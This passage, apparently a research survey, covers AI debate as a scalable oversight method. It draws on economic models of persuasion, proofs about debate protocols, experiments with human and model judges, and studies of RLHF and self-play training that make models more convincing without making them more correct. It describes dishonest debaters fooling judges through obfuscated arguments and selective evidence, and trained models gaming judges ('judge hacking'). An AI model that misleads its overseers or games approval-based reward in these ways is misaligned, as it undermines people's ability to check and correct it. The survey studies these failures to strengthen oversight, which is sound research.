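A simple example shows what can go wrong. A coin toss decides whether a speaker has to argue for a true claim or a false one, and the speaker earns 1 point if the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts true claims at rate $t$ and false ones at rate $f$, then

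$$\text{average reward} = \frac{t+f}{2}, \qquad \text{judge accuracy} = \frac{t+(1-f)}{2}.$$

At first $t$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.4, so the average reward is 0.60 and the judge is right 70% of the time. Training then makes the speaker more persuasive, raising $t$ to 0.9 and $f$ to 0.8. The average reward rises to 0.85, but the judge is now right only 55% of the time. The speaker gets the same reward whether the claim the judge accepts is true or false, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the training had gone well.

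When two speakers argue for opposite answers and the winner gets one point, their average reward is always 0.5 because one of them wins every time. This is so whether the truth wins 55% of the debates or 95%. Only the judge's accuracy shows whether greater skill has helped the true side.

### Words that nobody can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most economic models of communication into cheap talk models, where speakers can say anything without penalty, and disclosure models, where they can withhold facts but can't lie.

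With cheap talk, the lone speaker in the example can't tell the judge anything useful. If a phrase made the judge more likely to accept a claim, speakers could and would use it whether their claims were true or false. Then $t$ would equal $f$, and the judge would be right half the time.

Cheap talk can convey some information when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. Suppose a plumber knows how long a job will take, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 hours. The customer wants to book exactly the right time, but the plumber wants her to book an hour more than he needs. If she believed exact figures, he would add an hour to them. But he can truthfully call a job "small" if it needs less than 3 hours and "large" if it needs more. She then books the middle of the range, which is 1.5 hours for a small job and 6.5 for a large one. For a job of exactly 3 hours,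 he would like 4, which is halfway between the two bookings. He therefore prefers the small booking for any shorter job and the large one for any longer job, so he has no reason to lie.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that, under standard assumptions, the speaker always reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The listener can learn more when their interests are closer. If the plumber wanted only half an hour extra, he could credibly tell the customer which of three sizes the job was. If he wanted two and a half hours extra or more, he couldn't tell her anything she could rely on.

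Adding speakers doesn't remove the problem. Lu (2017) finds that even with several advisers, a listener who allows for small errors in what they observe still learns only a range. The paper also finds that the best advisers have small biases in opposite directions. Two debaters who each want to win also have opposite biases, but theirs are very large.

### Facts that speakers can show

A judge can do much better if speakers can prove what they say. For example, five people are selling cars that scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in an inspection. Each can show the result or keep quiet, but can't forge it. If they all kept quiet, a buyer would assume each car scored the average, 3, so the sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing their results. The buyer would then expect the remaining cars to average 2, so the seller with a 3 gains by showing it too. The seller with a 2 then does the same, and the buyer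 knows every score.

Economists call this unravelling. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (*Verification Required*, 2026) point out that it stops when checking takes substantial resources or evidence is sometimes missing, because a speaker who offers no proof may still be telling the truth. Suppose a speaker with a true claim can prove it 60% of the time. The judge does best to reject anything unproven, since only 29% of unproven claims are true. So $t$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 0, and the judge is right 80% of the time, but she rejects the 40% of true claims that can't be proved.

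Mahmud and colleagues had language models play both roles in a game of this kind, set in recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender could mix verifiable and unverifiable claims, and the receiver had to pay for each check. Models that did well as senders often did worse as receivers, as we would expect if producing and evaluating arguments are separate skills.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that whether it helps to hear from both sides depends on the judge. If she knows which facts might exist and what each party wants, she can treat a party's silence as a sign that the facts are against it, and hearing from one party may be enough. If she is naive or badly informed, competition between the parties doesn't generally bring out the truth, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

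According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the parties reveal everything if, whatever the facts are, at least one of them wants those facts known. Two makers of similar painkillers don't meet this condition, because each will advertise the other drug's weaknesses but neither will mention a side effect that both drugs share. Two people arguing over a yes-or-no question meet it as long as one of them is arguing for the true answer and can show the relevant facts.

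### Paying for one-sided searches

The parties also have to find the facts before they can present them. In 1999 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why paying two advocates to search for evidence can be better than paying one impartial investigator.

Suppose a council can raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. It can have an investigator search for evidence for raising the limit and for evidence for lowering it, and each search succeeds half the time. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the council leaves the limit alone, just as it would with no evidence. The council can't see how hard the investigator worked, so it pays the investigator only when the limit changes.

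An investigator who searches for one kind of evidence earns her fee half the time. Searching for both kinds is twice the work for the same pay, because she finds exactly one of them half the time. If the council instead hires one advocate for each change and pays the one whose change it adopts, both have a reason to search, because an advocate who finds nothing is never paid.

This partly answers Dogramaci's doubts about the two engineers who each argue for one bridge design. One-sided search can be worthwhile even if nobody searches better that way, because it is easier to reward. But this advantage matters only where somebody else pays for the search and sees only the decision. One drawback is that each advocate will hide whatever hurts her case, and the judge has to rely on the other advocate to find it.

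### Persuading without lying

Even a speaker who must report everything can mislead a judge by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

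With no investigation, she acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates a share $x$ of the innocent. For example, he might establish only whether the defendant was in the neighbourhood that night. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x},$$

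and this is at least one half as long as $0.7x \le 0.3$, or $x \le 3/7$. So he picks an investigation that incriminates exactly three in seven of the innocent. The judge convicts a share

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

of the defendants, 30 of them guilty and 30 innocent.

She reasons correctly, and nobody lies to her. But she is right about only 70 defendants in 100, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without listening. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation. In the terms of the first example, $t$ is 1 and $f$ is 3/7, and he would gain nothing from reducing $f$.

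An opponent could spoil this plan. An incriminating result leaves the judge exactly undecided, so any further fact that made guilt slightly less likely would lead her to acquit. A defence lawyer would therefore order another test if he could. The plan works only if the prosecutor alone decides what to look for. A model is in the same position when it alone chooses what to tell its judge.

### The case for debate

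A developer who wants to reward an AI system for good answers needs someone who can recognise them, and people may not be able to do so on hard questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second system point out the flaws. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and each system learns to win.

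The idea that truth wins arguments rests on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything that is true, while an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If this premise holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every fact about the two places, because each debater chooses the reply that most damages the opponent's case. If both debate well, this one exchange is evidence of how all the others would have gone, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence of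 which opening move was better.

The debaters don't have to disagree. Lawyers and tournament debaters defend the side they are given, but these systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one. No system is required to defend a false answer, though one may do so if it predicts that the falsehood will go undetected.

Their mathematical argument is about how hard a question a limited judge can settle. One example is the number of primes below a billion, which nobody could count by hand. Alice states the total and how many of those primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add the counts in each round and check whether that one number is prime.

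The general theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge whose time is limited in the same way can reach the right answer to any of these problems. With a single debater, the same judge could check only answers that have a short proof.

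The premise also needs something the judge can eventually check. Irving and colleagues say there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their own small test, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two opposed programs chose them.

### Debates that end too soon

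Real judges will only listen for so long. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debates in which each side can reveal a fixed number of facts about the world. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. If each debater can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on, the truth wins, because either of them can reveal all the relevant facts. If each can reveal one fact fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible.

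Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work, and the judge initially gives each part an even chance of working. All ten do work, but if the honest debater has time to show her only five, she will still see only a 1 in 32 chance that the machine works. The dishonest debater just has to avoid showing her the rest. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the honest one has to use a turn to explain away.

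Debates go better when the pieces of evidence are independent, because each then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount and the order doesn't matter. But a short debate can still mislead her. Suppose there are ten small pieces of evidence for the truth, each of which doubles the odds in its favour, and two large pieces against it, each of which divides the odds by eight. Starting from even odds, a judge who hears two arguments from each side ends up at

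$$\frac{2^2}{8^2} = \frac{1}{16},$$

so she is 94% sure of the wrong answer. If she had heard everything, the odds would have been $2^{10}/8^2 = 16$, and she would have been 94% sure of the right one. So a limit on length favours the side with a few striking arguments over the side with many modest ones.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign. If it makes a large difference who speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

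One remedy is to make debaters commit to claims. If the dishonest debater has to say which part of the machine is broken, the judge can look at that part and settle the matter. Irving and colleagues rely on commitments like this to keep debates short. But a debater, even an honest one, might insist that some part is broken without knowing which.

### When nobody can find the mistake

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. The dishonest side kept finding new tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each one. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. For AI systems, they proposed saving a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement. The opponent could then question the copy, which wouldn't know how the debate had gone after that. But they had no remedy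 for "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

They illustrate the problem with a 617-digit number called RSA-2048, which is the product of two primes. The example assumes that neither debater can find those primes, but the honest debater can still prove that the number isn't prime. For instance, if $n$ is an odd prime, dividing $2^{n-1}$ by $n$ always leaves a remainder of 1. For 15 the remainder is 4, which proves that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. Similar tests work on much larger numbers.

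The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so, in a slightly tidied version of the example, he picks some number $X$ below that square root and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to $X$.
2. It has no prime factor between $X$ and its square root.
3. So it is prime.

One of the first two claims is false, and the honest debater knows it. But to say which, she would have to know roughly where the factor is. If she guesses, her opponent can split the range again, and she would have to keep guessing right until she had in effect factored the number. She can say only that his argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and he can say the same about her proof.

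The method of counting primes by halves has the same weakness. Bob has to know which of Alice's two figures is wrong, so he has to be able to count the primes himself. The PSPACE theorem assumes he can, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, because the judge could learn that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. They were more worried about physics, where they could construct arguments of this kind for every question they had studied, and where honest arguments were also long and a single error could easily undermine them. They suggest that the dishonest debater keep adding claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, many of the claims are false, and the debater can argue from them without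 knowing which ones they are.

Random checks help little. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks 20, she finds the mistake about 2% of the time. If she accepts every argument that passes her checks, she accepts all the honest arguments and 98% of the dishonest ones, so $t$ is 1, $f$ is 0.98 and she is right 51% of the time.

### Making fragile arguments lose

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, under suitable rules, the debater with the right answer can expect the larger reward even with limited computing power. The judge still checks only a small part of the argument, but the debaters have to write out all of it. In the original kind of debate, they could go straight to the disputed part.

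The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), first published in 2025, avoids that extra writing by changing what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how probable each one is, rather than find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability he got wrong and say whether his figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

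In the prime-number example, Bob can give each half of Alice's argument a 50% chance of being correct. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she can only guess which estimate is too low. Her ignorance protected her under the older rules, but now it counts against her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win under this protocol if she has a stable argument made of claims she can settle. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with not much more computing power than she has, even if neither of them can find her mistake.

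An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't make a large difference to its conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all hold isn't stable. If each step is 99.99% certain, the conclusion is 99% certain, but if each is only 99% certain, it falls to

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

Bob can therefore defeat a correct proof by being very slightly too doubtful about every step, and Alice will struggle to show that any one figure is wrong. The protocol rejects arguments this fragile, whether they are true or false. This keeps $f$ low, but it also makes $t$ low for truths supported only by fragile arguments, which may include many truths in mathematics. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the 2026 version corrects the error.

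Independent evidence can make an argument stable, since a conclusion that rests on many separate observations can survive the loss of a few. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that it is hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. An AI system could present twenty pieces that all go back to one source, and the judge would become far too confident.

Another limitation is that Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The proof assumes her strategy is fixed and constructs his by playing her against herself many times. In training, both strategies would change at once.

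The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes that dependence. Alice again breaks her claim into parts, but she also says which are true. Bob can either pick one part to continue with or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose everyone accepts that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 sound papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from her 66 has a better than one in four chance of exposing her, and ten random picks would do it about 95% of the time. If she had said that 50 of the 99 papers supported her, a single wrongly counted paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to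 find it. He could win by pointing out that her argument has this weakness.

The saving grows when each paper's claim rests on further claims. If each claim splits into 99 parts, three levels produce almost a million small claims, but a random path chosen in Bob's way reaches a false one at least once in $4^3 = 64$ attempts on average. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, for every question and not just on average.

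Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement is the verdicts people give when asked. To trust more delicate arguments, researchers would have to make assumptions about how people's judgements on different questions are related.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can often choose among several accurate ways of winning, and can use that choice to steer the judge's beliefs about something else.

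These proofs about debate also depend on the judge answering the last, smallest questions correctly. People sometimes get such questions wrong, and debaters can influence which question comes last. A judge who is right about 99% of small questions may still be easy to mislead if the dishonest debater knows which 1% she gets wrong and can steer the debate to those questions. Irving and colleagues raised a version of this worry, because people tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. They thought debate would work once judges were good enough, and that training, better instructions or a majority vote among several judges might help people who weren't.

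## How well people and models judge debates between AI systems

The proofs about debate assume that the judge answers the last, smallest questions correctly. To test real judges, researchers have mostly taken existing models, told each one which answer to defend, and counted how often a judge picks the correct answer. The researchers don't train the debaters in these experiments, so the judges don't face arguments that training has shaped to win them over.

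Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for an answer that is right half the time. The consultant represents a bad case of training on human approval, where a model has learned to sound right and the judge can't tell whether it is right.

### Judges who can't see the evidence

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and her colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reported the first clear success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which debaters had more time to argue. The debaters were human, many from New York University's debate team, and had read a science-fiction story. The judge started with only a question about the story and two possible answers. Each debater defended one answer and could show the judge short passages, which the software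 marked as genuine. A round could reveal about 1.8% of a typical story.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. As speakers become more skilful, honest debaters should therefore miss less, while dishonest consultants should hide more. Judges also contributed to the errors by ending a third of the failed debates after one round or just after changing their minds, so the debaters could not respond to their latest thinking.

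Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested how the persuasiveness of language models affects the accuracy of their judges. To make a model more persuasive without training it, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This selection didn't use the correct answers. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

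| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the whole story get about 89% of such questions right, so human judges did nearly as well with debate as they would have by reading the story. Khan and colleagues also found that judges' confidence helped indicate which verdicts were right. Judges were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their debate verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

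The experiment by Khan and colleagues is the best evidence that truth has an advantage in debate, but that advantage depends on the verified quotes. They point out that without the quotes, a dishonest debater could invent another story in which the wrong answer is right. Their experiment resembles the economists' disclosure models.

### Judges who have the same information

A judge who hasn't read a text may benefit from debate just because the debaters reveal parts of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. These tasks made up six of the nine sets of questions and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. The judge's only disadvantage in them was usually that it was a weaker model. In the other three sets, only the debaters could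 see an article.

Debate beat consultancy in all nine tasks. But when no information was hidden from the judges, they did little or no better after a debate than when they answered the question alone. When an article was hidden from them, debate helped, but less than letting them read the article.

Beating consultancy is weak evidence that debate is useful, because consultancy can make a judge less accurate than she would be alone. Suppose she is right 80% of the time without help. With a consultant who argues for the true answer half the time, she accepts every true claim and 60% of false ones, so she is right 70% of the time. If she is right 78% of the time after a debate, debate is 8 points better than consultancy but 2 points worse than no help.

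Kenton and colleagues also let the speaker choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced judges as easily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When the speaker faced an opponent, judges accepted its right answers slightly less often and its wrong answers much less often. An opponent can therefore be useful even when it hardly changes average accuracy, because a developer who rewards accepted answers would reward fewer wrong ones.

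### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have firm views on questions that matter to them, unlike questions about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. The participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones do. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between two copies of GPT-4o, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

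The detailed figures imply that judges ended up siding with the consultant in 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% of sessions where it was wrong. Even among people with mainstream views who started with the right answer, only 39.5% kept it when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Across all sessions, people with mainstream views went from right to wrong 22.9% of the time after consultancy and 8.6% after debate. Sceptics gained 7 points from debate and 5 from consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

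The judges were also too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so those who had heard a consultant would have scored better by always saying 50%.

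Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects on which people can have an opinion without knowing much, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated which was true. One pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban what doesn't exist. The judges had no verified quotes and weren't allowed to look anything up.

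Of the 92 people who gave their own answers about statements and then judged a debate on them, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. Nineteen switched to the right answer and only four switched away from it. Of the 80 people who heard a consultant instead, 41 were right before and 39 after, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than debate produced.

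The 19 switches towards the truth, against four away from it, are good evidence that debate moved people in the right direction, but not very far. Guessing could fairly easily produce 53 right answers from 92 people, and the 9-point lead over the consultancy group could also be chance. Most of the improvement came from people who had started with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to only 44%. When Carro and colleagues asked another group, after the debate, about a different statement on the same subject, 58.4% were right, too few to rule out guessing.

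The same debates had mixed effects on model judges:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant only for people, GPT-5.2 and the very small model Gemma. The larger models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be persuaded to give up correct answers. The difference between people and models may therefore depend more on what they already knew than on how well they weigh arguments.

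Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false general belief into each model judge's instructions, so that some judges would start out mistaken. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and that of GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51%, because judges with a true belief did slightly better after debate and those with a false one did slightly worse. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view unless the debate offered strong enough reasons to give it up. A judge that kept its assigned belief may only have been following those instructions.

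### Juries

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that diverse juries could make judge hacking harder, and Carro and colleagues set out to test the idea. If seven jurors are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on only about 0.3%. But seven copies of one model are all wrong on the same 10%, so a majority vote doesn't reduce the error rate, and a debater who can fool one copy can fool the rest.

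Carro and colleagues first tried voting. They put people who had watched the same debate into groups of three and took the majority vote as each group's verdict. The groups were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people.

Much of this gain is arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, their majority is right with probability

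$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

When each voter has a 48% chance of being right, the majority is right 47% of the time, and when each has a 61% chance, the majority is right 66% of the time. Individual voters' accuracy rose 13 points after the debate, from roughly 48% to 61%, so we would expect the groups' accuracy to rise about 19 points. Voting exaggerates the voters' existing lean, so it makes the verdict worse where most of them are wrong. Weighting votes by confidence helps if confident people are right more often, as they were here. Among those who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone.

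Talking in small groups for three to ten minutes after a debate did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose. Groups do much better on logic puzzles, where someone who has found the answer can prove it to the others, but these jurors could only repeat what the debaters had told them.

Discussion between models sometimes made their judgments worse. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, again giving some a true general belief and others a false one. In panels of three, outvoted judges with the true belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief abandoned a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges who were right switched more often even though they had been more confident. When the instructions required a panel of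 three to agree, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, outvoted judges abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports the case for diverse juries, but the judges in these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so we can't tell which kind of diversity helped. The test was also mild, because the researchers chose the debaters' statements in advance, whereas a debater looking for a jury's weak points would choose its own.

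### Arguing for the other side

In these experiments the researchers decide which debater has the false answer, but the model defending it might have given that answer anyway. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied insincerity instead of falsehood. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and treated an answer as the model's belief if it stayed the same when the question was reworded. That left 145 questions. The models then debated both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

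All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. Haiku, the judge, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was defending it. If it shared most of the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when defending those opinions, even if they had argued equally well for both sides.

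A second test, however, weighs against the idea that truth has a natural advantage. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of a question, without knowing which side the model believed. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and those arguments tended to cite more evidence. So the models seem to have argued at least as well for positions they rejected. The test isn't decisive, because the questions have no agreed answers and GPT-5's own preferences may have affected its ratings.

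Two other results from these debates are discouraging. When the models had information that the judge would probably disagree with them, they often chose to defend the judge's opinion instead of their own. When the debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, the second speaker won far more than half the debates in nearly every pairing, which is Kovařík and Carey's warning sign.

### Judges who check

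*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the clearest account of when debate helps a judge. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for it. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. Neither speaker has to defend an answer it rejects, so comparing debate with a lone proposer is fairer than the usual comparison with a consultant.

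Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 instead of simple accuracy, because a judge who approves every solution can be fairly accurate without catching any mistakes. If 74% of the solutions are correct, that judge is 74% accurate. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. The same judge would get 85 out of 100 for the correct solutions and zero for the incorrect ones, or about 43 overall.

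Adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of speakers and judges tested, though one of those gains halved when the judge had simpler instructions. The judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two it was no better, so it could not help the judge. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judges in the successful pairings nearly always worked through the solution themselves, whether or not there was a critic. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% of cases and mostly summarised what the critic had said.

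Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when both the critic knows better and the judge checks the critic's claims. They can't show that each condition is necessary, because they tested five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well. One independent critique produced the whole benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Adding a second advocate for a solution didn't produce that benefit in the two pairings where they tried it.

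Copying worked only because these critics were free to agree with a good solution. If a critic attacks every solution, the judge learns nothing from its disagreement and has to look at its reasons. For a programming problem, the critic can name an input on which the program fails, and a judge who could never have found that input can still work out what the program does with it. Similarly, Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't have found the right passage in a story they hadn't read, but they could read the passage when it was shown to them. An argument is most informative to a judge who doesn't already know the answer and who can, and does, test the reasons given for it.

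## What training on an audience's approval selects for

Training on approval adapts a speaker's arguments to a particular judge, which didn't happen in those debate experiments. If the audience also hears no trained rebuttal, its own judgement is the only check on the speaker's accuracy. Training could then make false claims more common in two ways. It might select for them directly, if they win more approval than true ones. Or it might select for something else that audiences like, such as confidence or detail, and increase false claims as a by-product.

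### Rewarding answers that nobody could check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check models' answers to questions about a story, or programs the models had written. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks.

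Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only the beginning of the story, which by GPT-4o's estimate left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. When they reran the original set-up, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

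They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason in writing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell. They repeated only one of the original settings and didn't test it on people.

Wen's team replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that real people often can't check a long article in the time they have, so a judge without access to the story is realistic. That fairly defends using an uninformed judge, but not using a model that couldn't know the answer either. Such a model can gain more approval only by arguing better for its guesses. The story experiment therefore shows what approval selects for when neither the judge nor the model can know the truth, and it provides little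 evidence about RLHF in general.

The programming result may be more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from passing each problem's two easiest tests, so this result isn't really a case of training on approval.

### How far a model can fool its judge

School maths problems contain all the information needed to solve them, and approval can still come apart from accuracy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models trained by self-play, which means against copies of themselves, and a judge with no answer key supplied the reward. For a model with four billion parameters, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%. The share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. (It was this low partly because the set-up suppressed written working.)

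The model's wrong answers became more convincing, though no more frequent. The original judge now accepted 89% of them, up from 65%. When the model was instead rewarded for matching the correct answer, with the same data and method, its accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge became no easier to fool.

Some researchers think the speed of this judge hacking depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared this idea with a simpler one, that the speed depends on how good the judge is. Wang trained two small models on school maths against eight fixed judges, in 12 pairings. The judges answered yes or no without any working. Wang counted a judge as half fooled when the share of wrong answers it rejected had halved, for example from 80% to 40%.

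These are the results for the three main judges from one family, with sizes in billions of parameters:

| Trained model | Judge | Judge scores a right answer above a wrong one | Training steps until half fooled | Fooled by the end | Model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 74% | 19 | 98% | 33%, 9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 84% | 26 | 82% | 33%, 25% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 89% | about 190 | 37% | 33%, 33% |
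| 1.5 | 1.5 | 68% | 21 | 97% | 61%, 43% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 81% | 37 | 65% | 61%, 59% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 87% | 90 | 41% | 61%, 61% |

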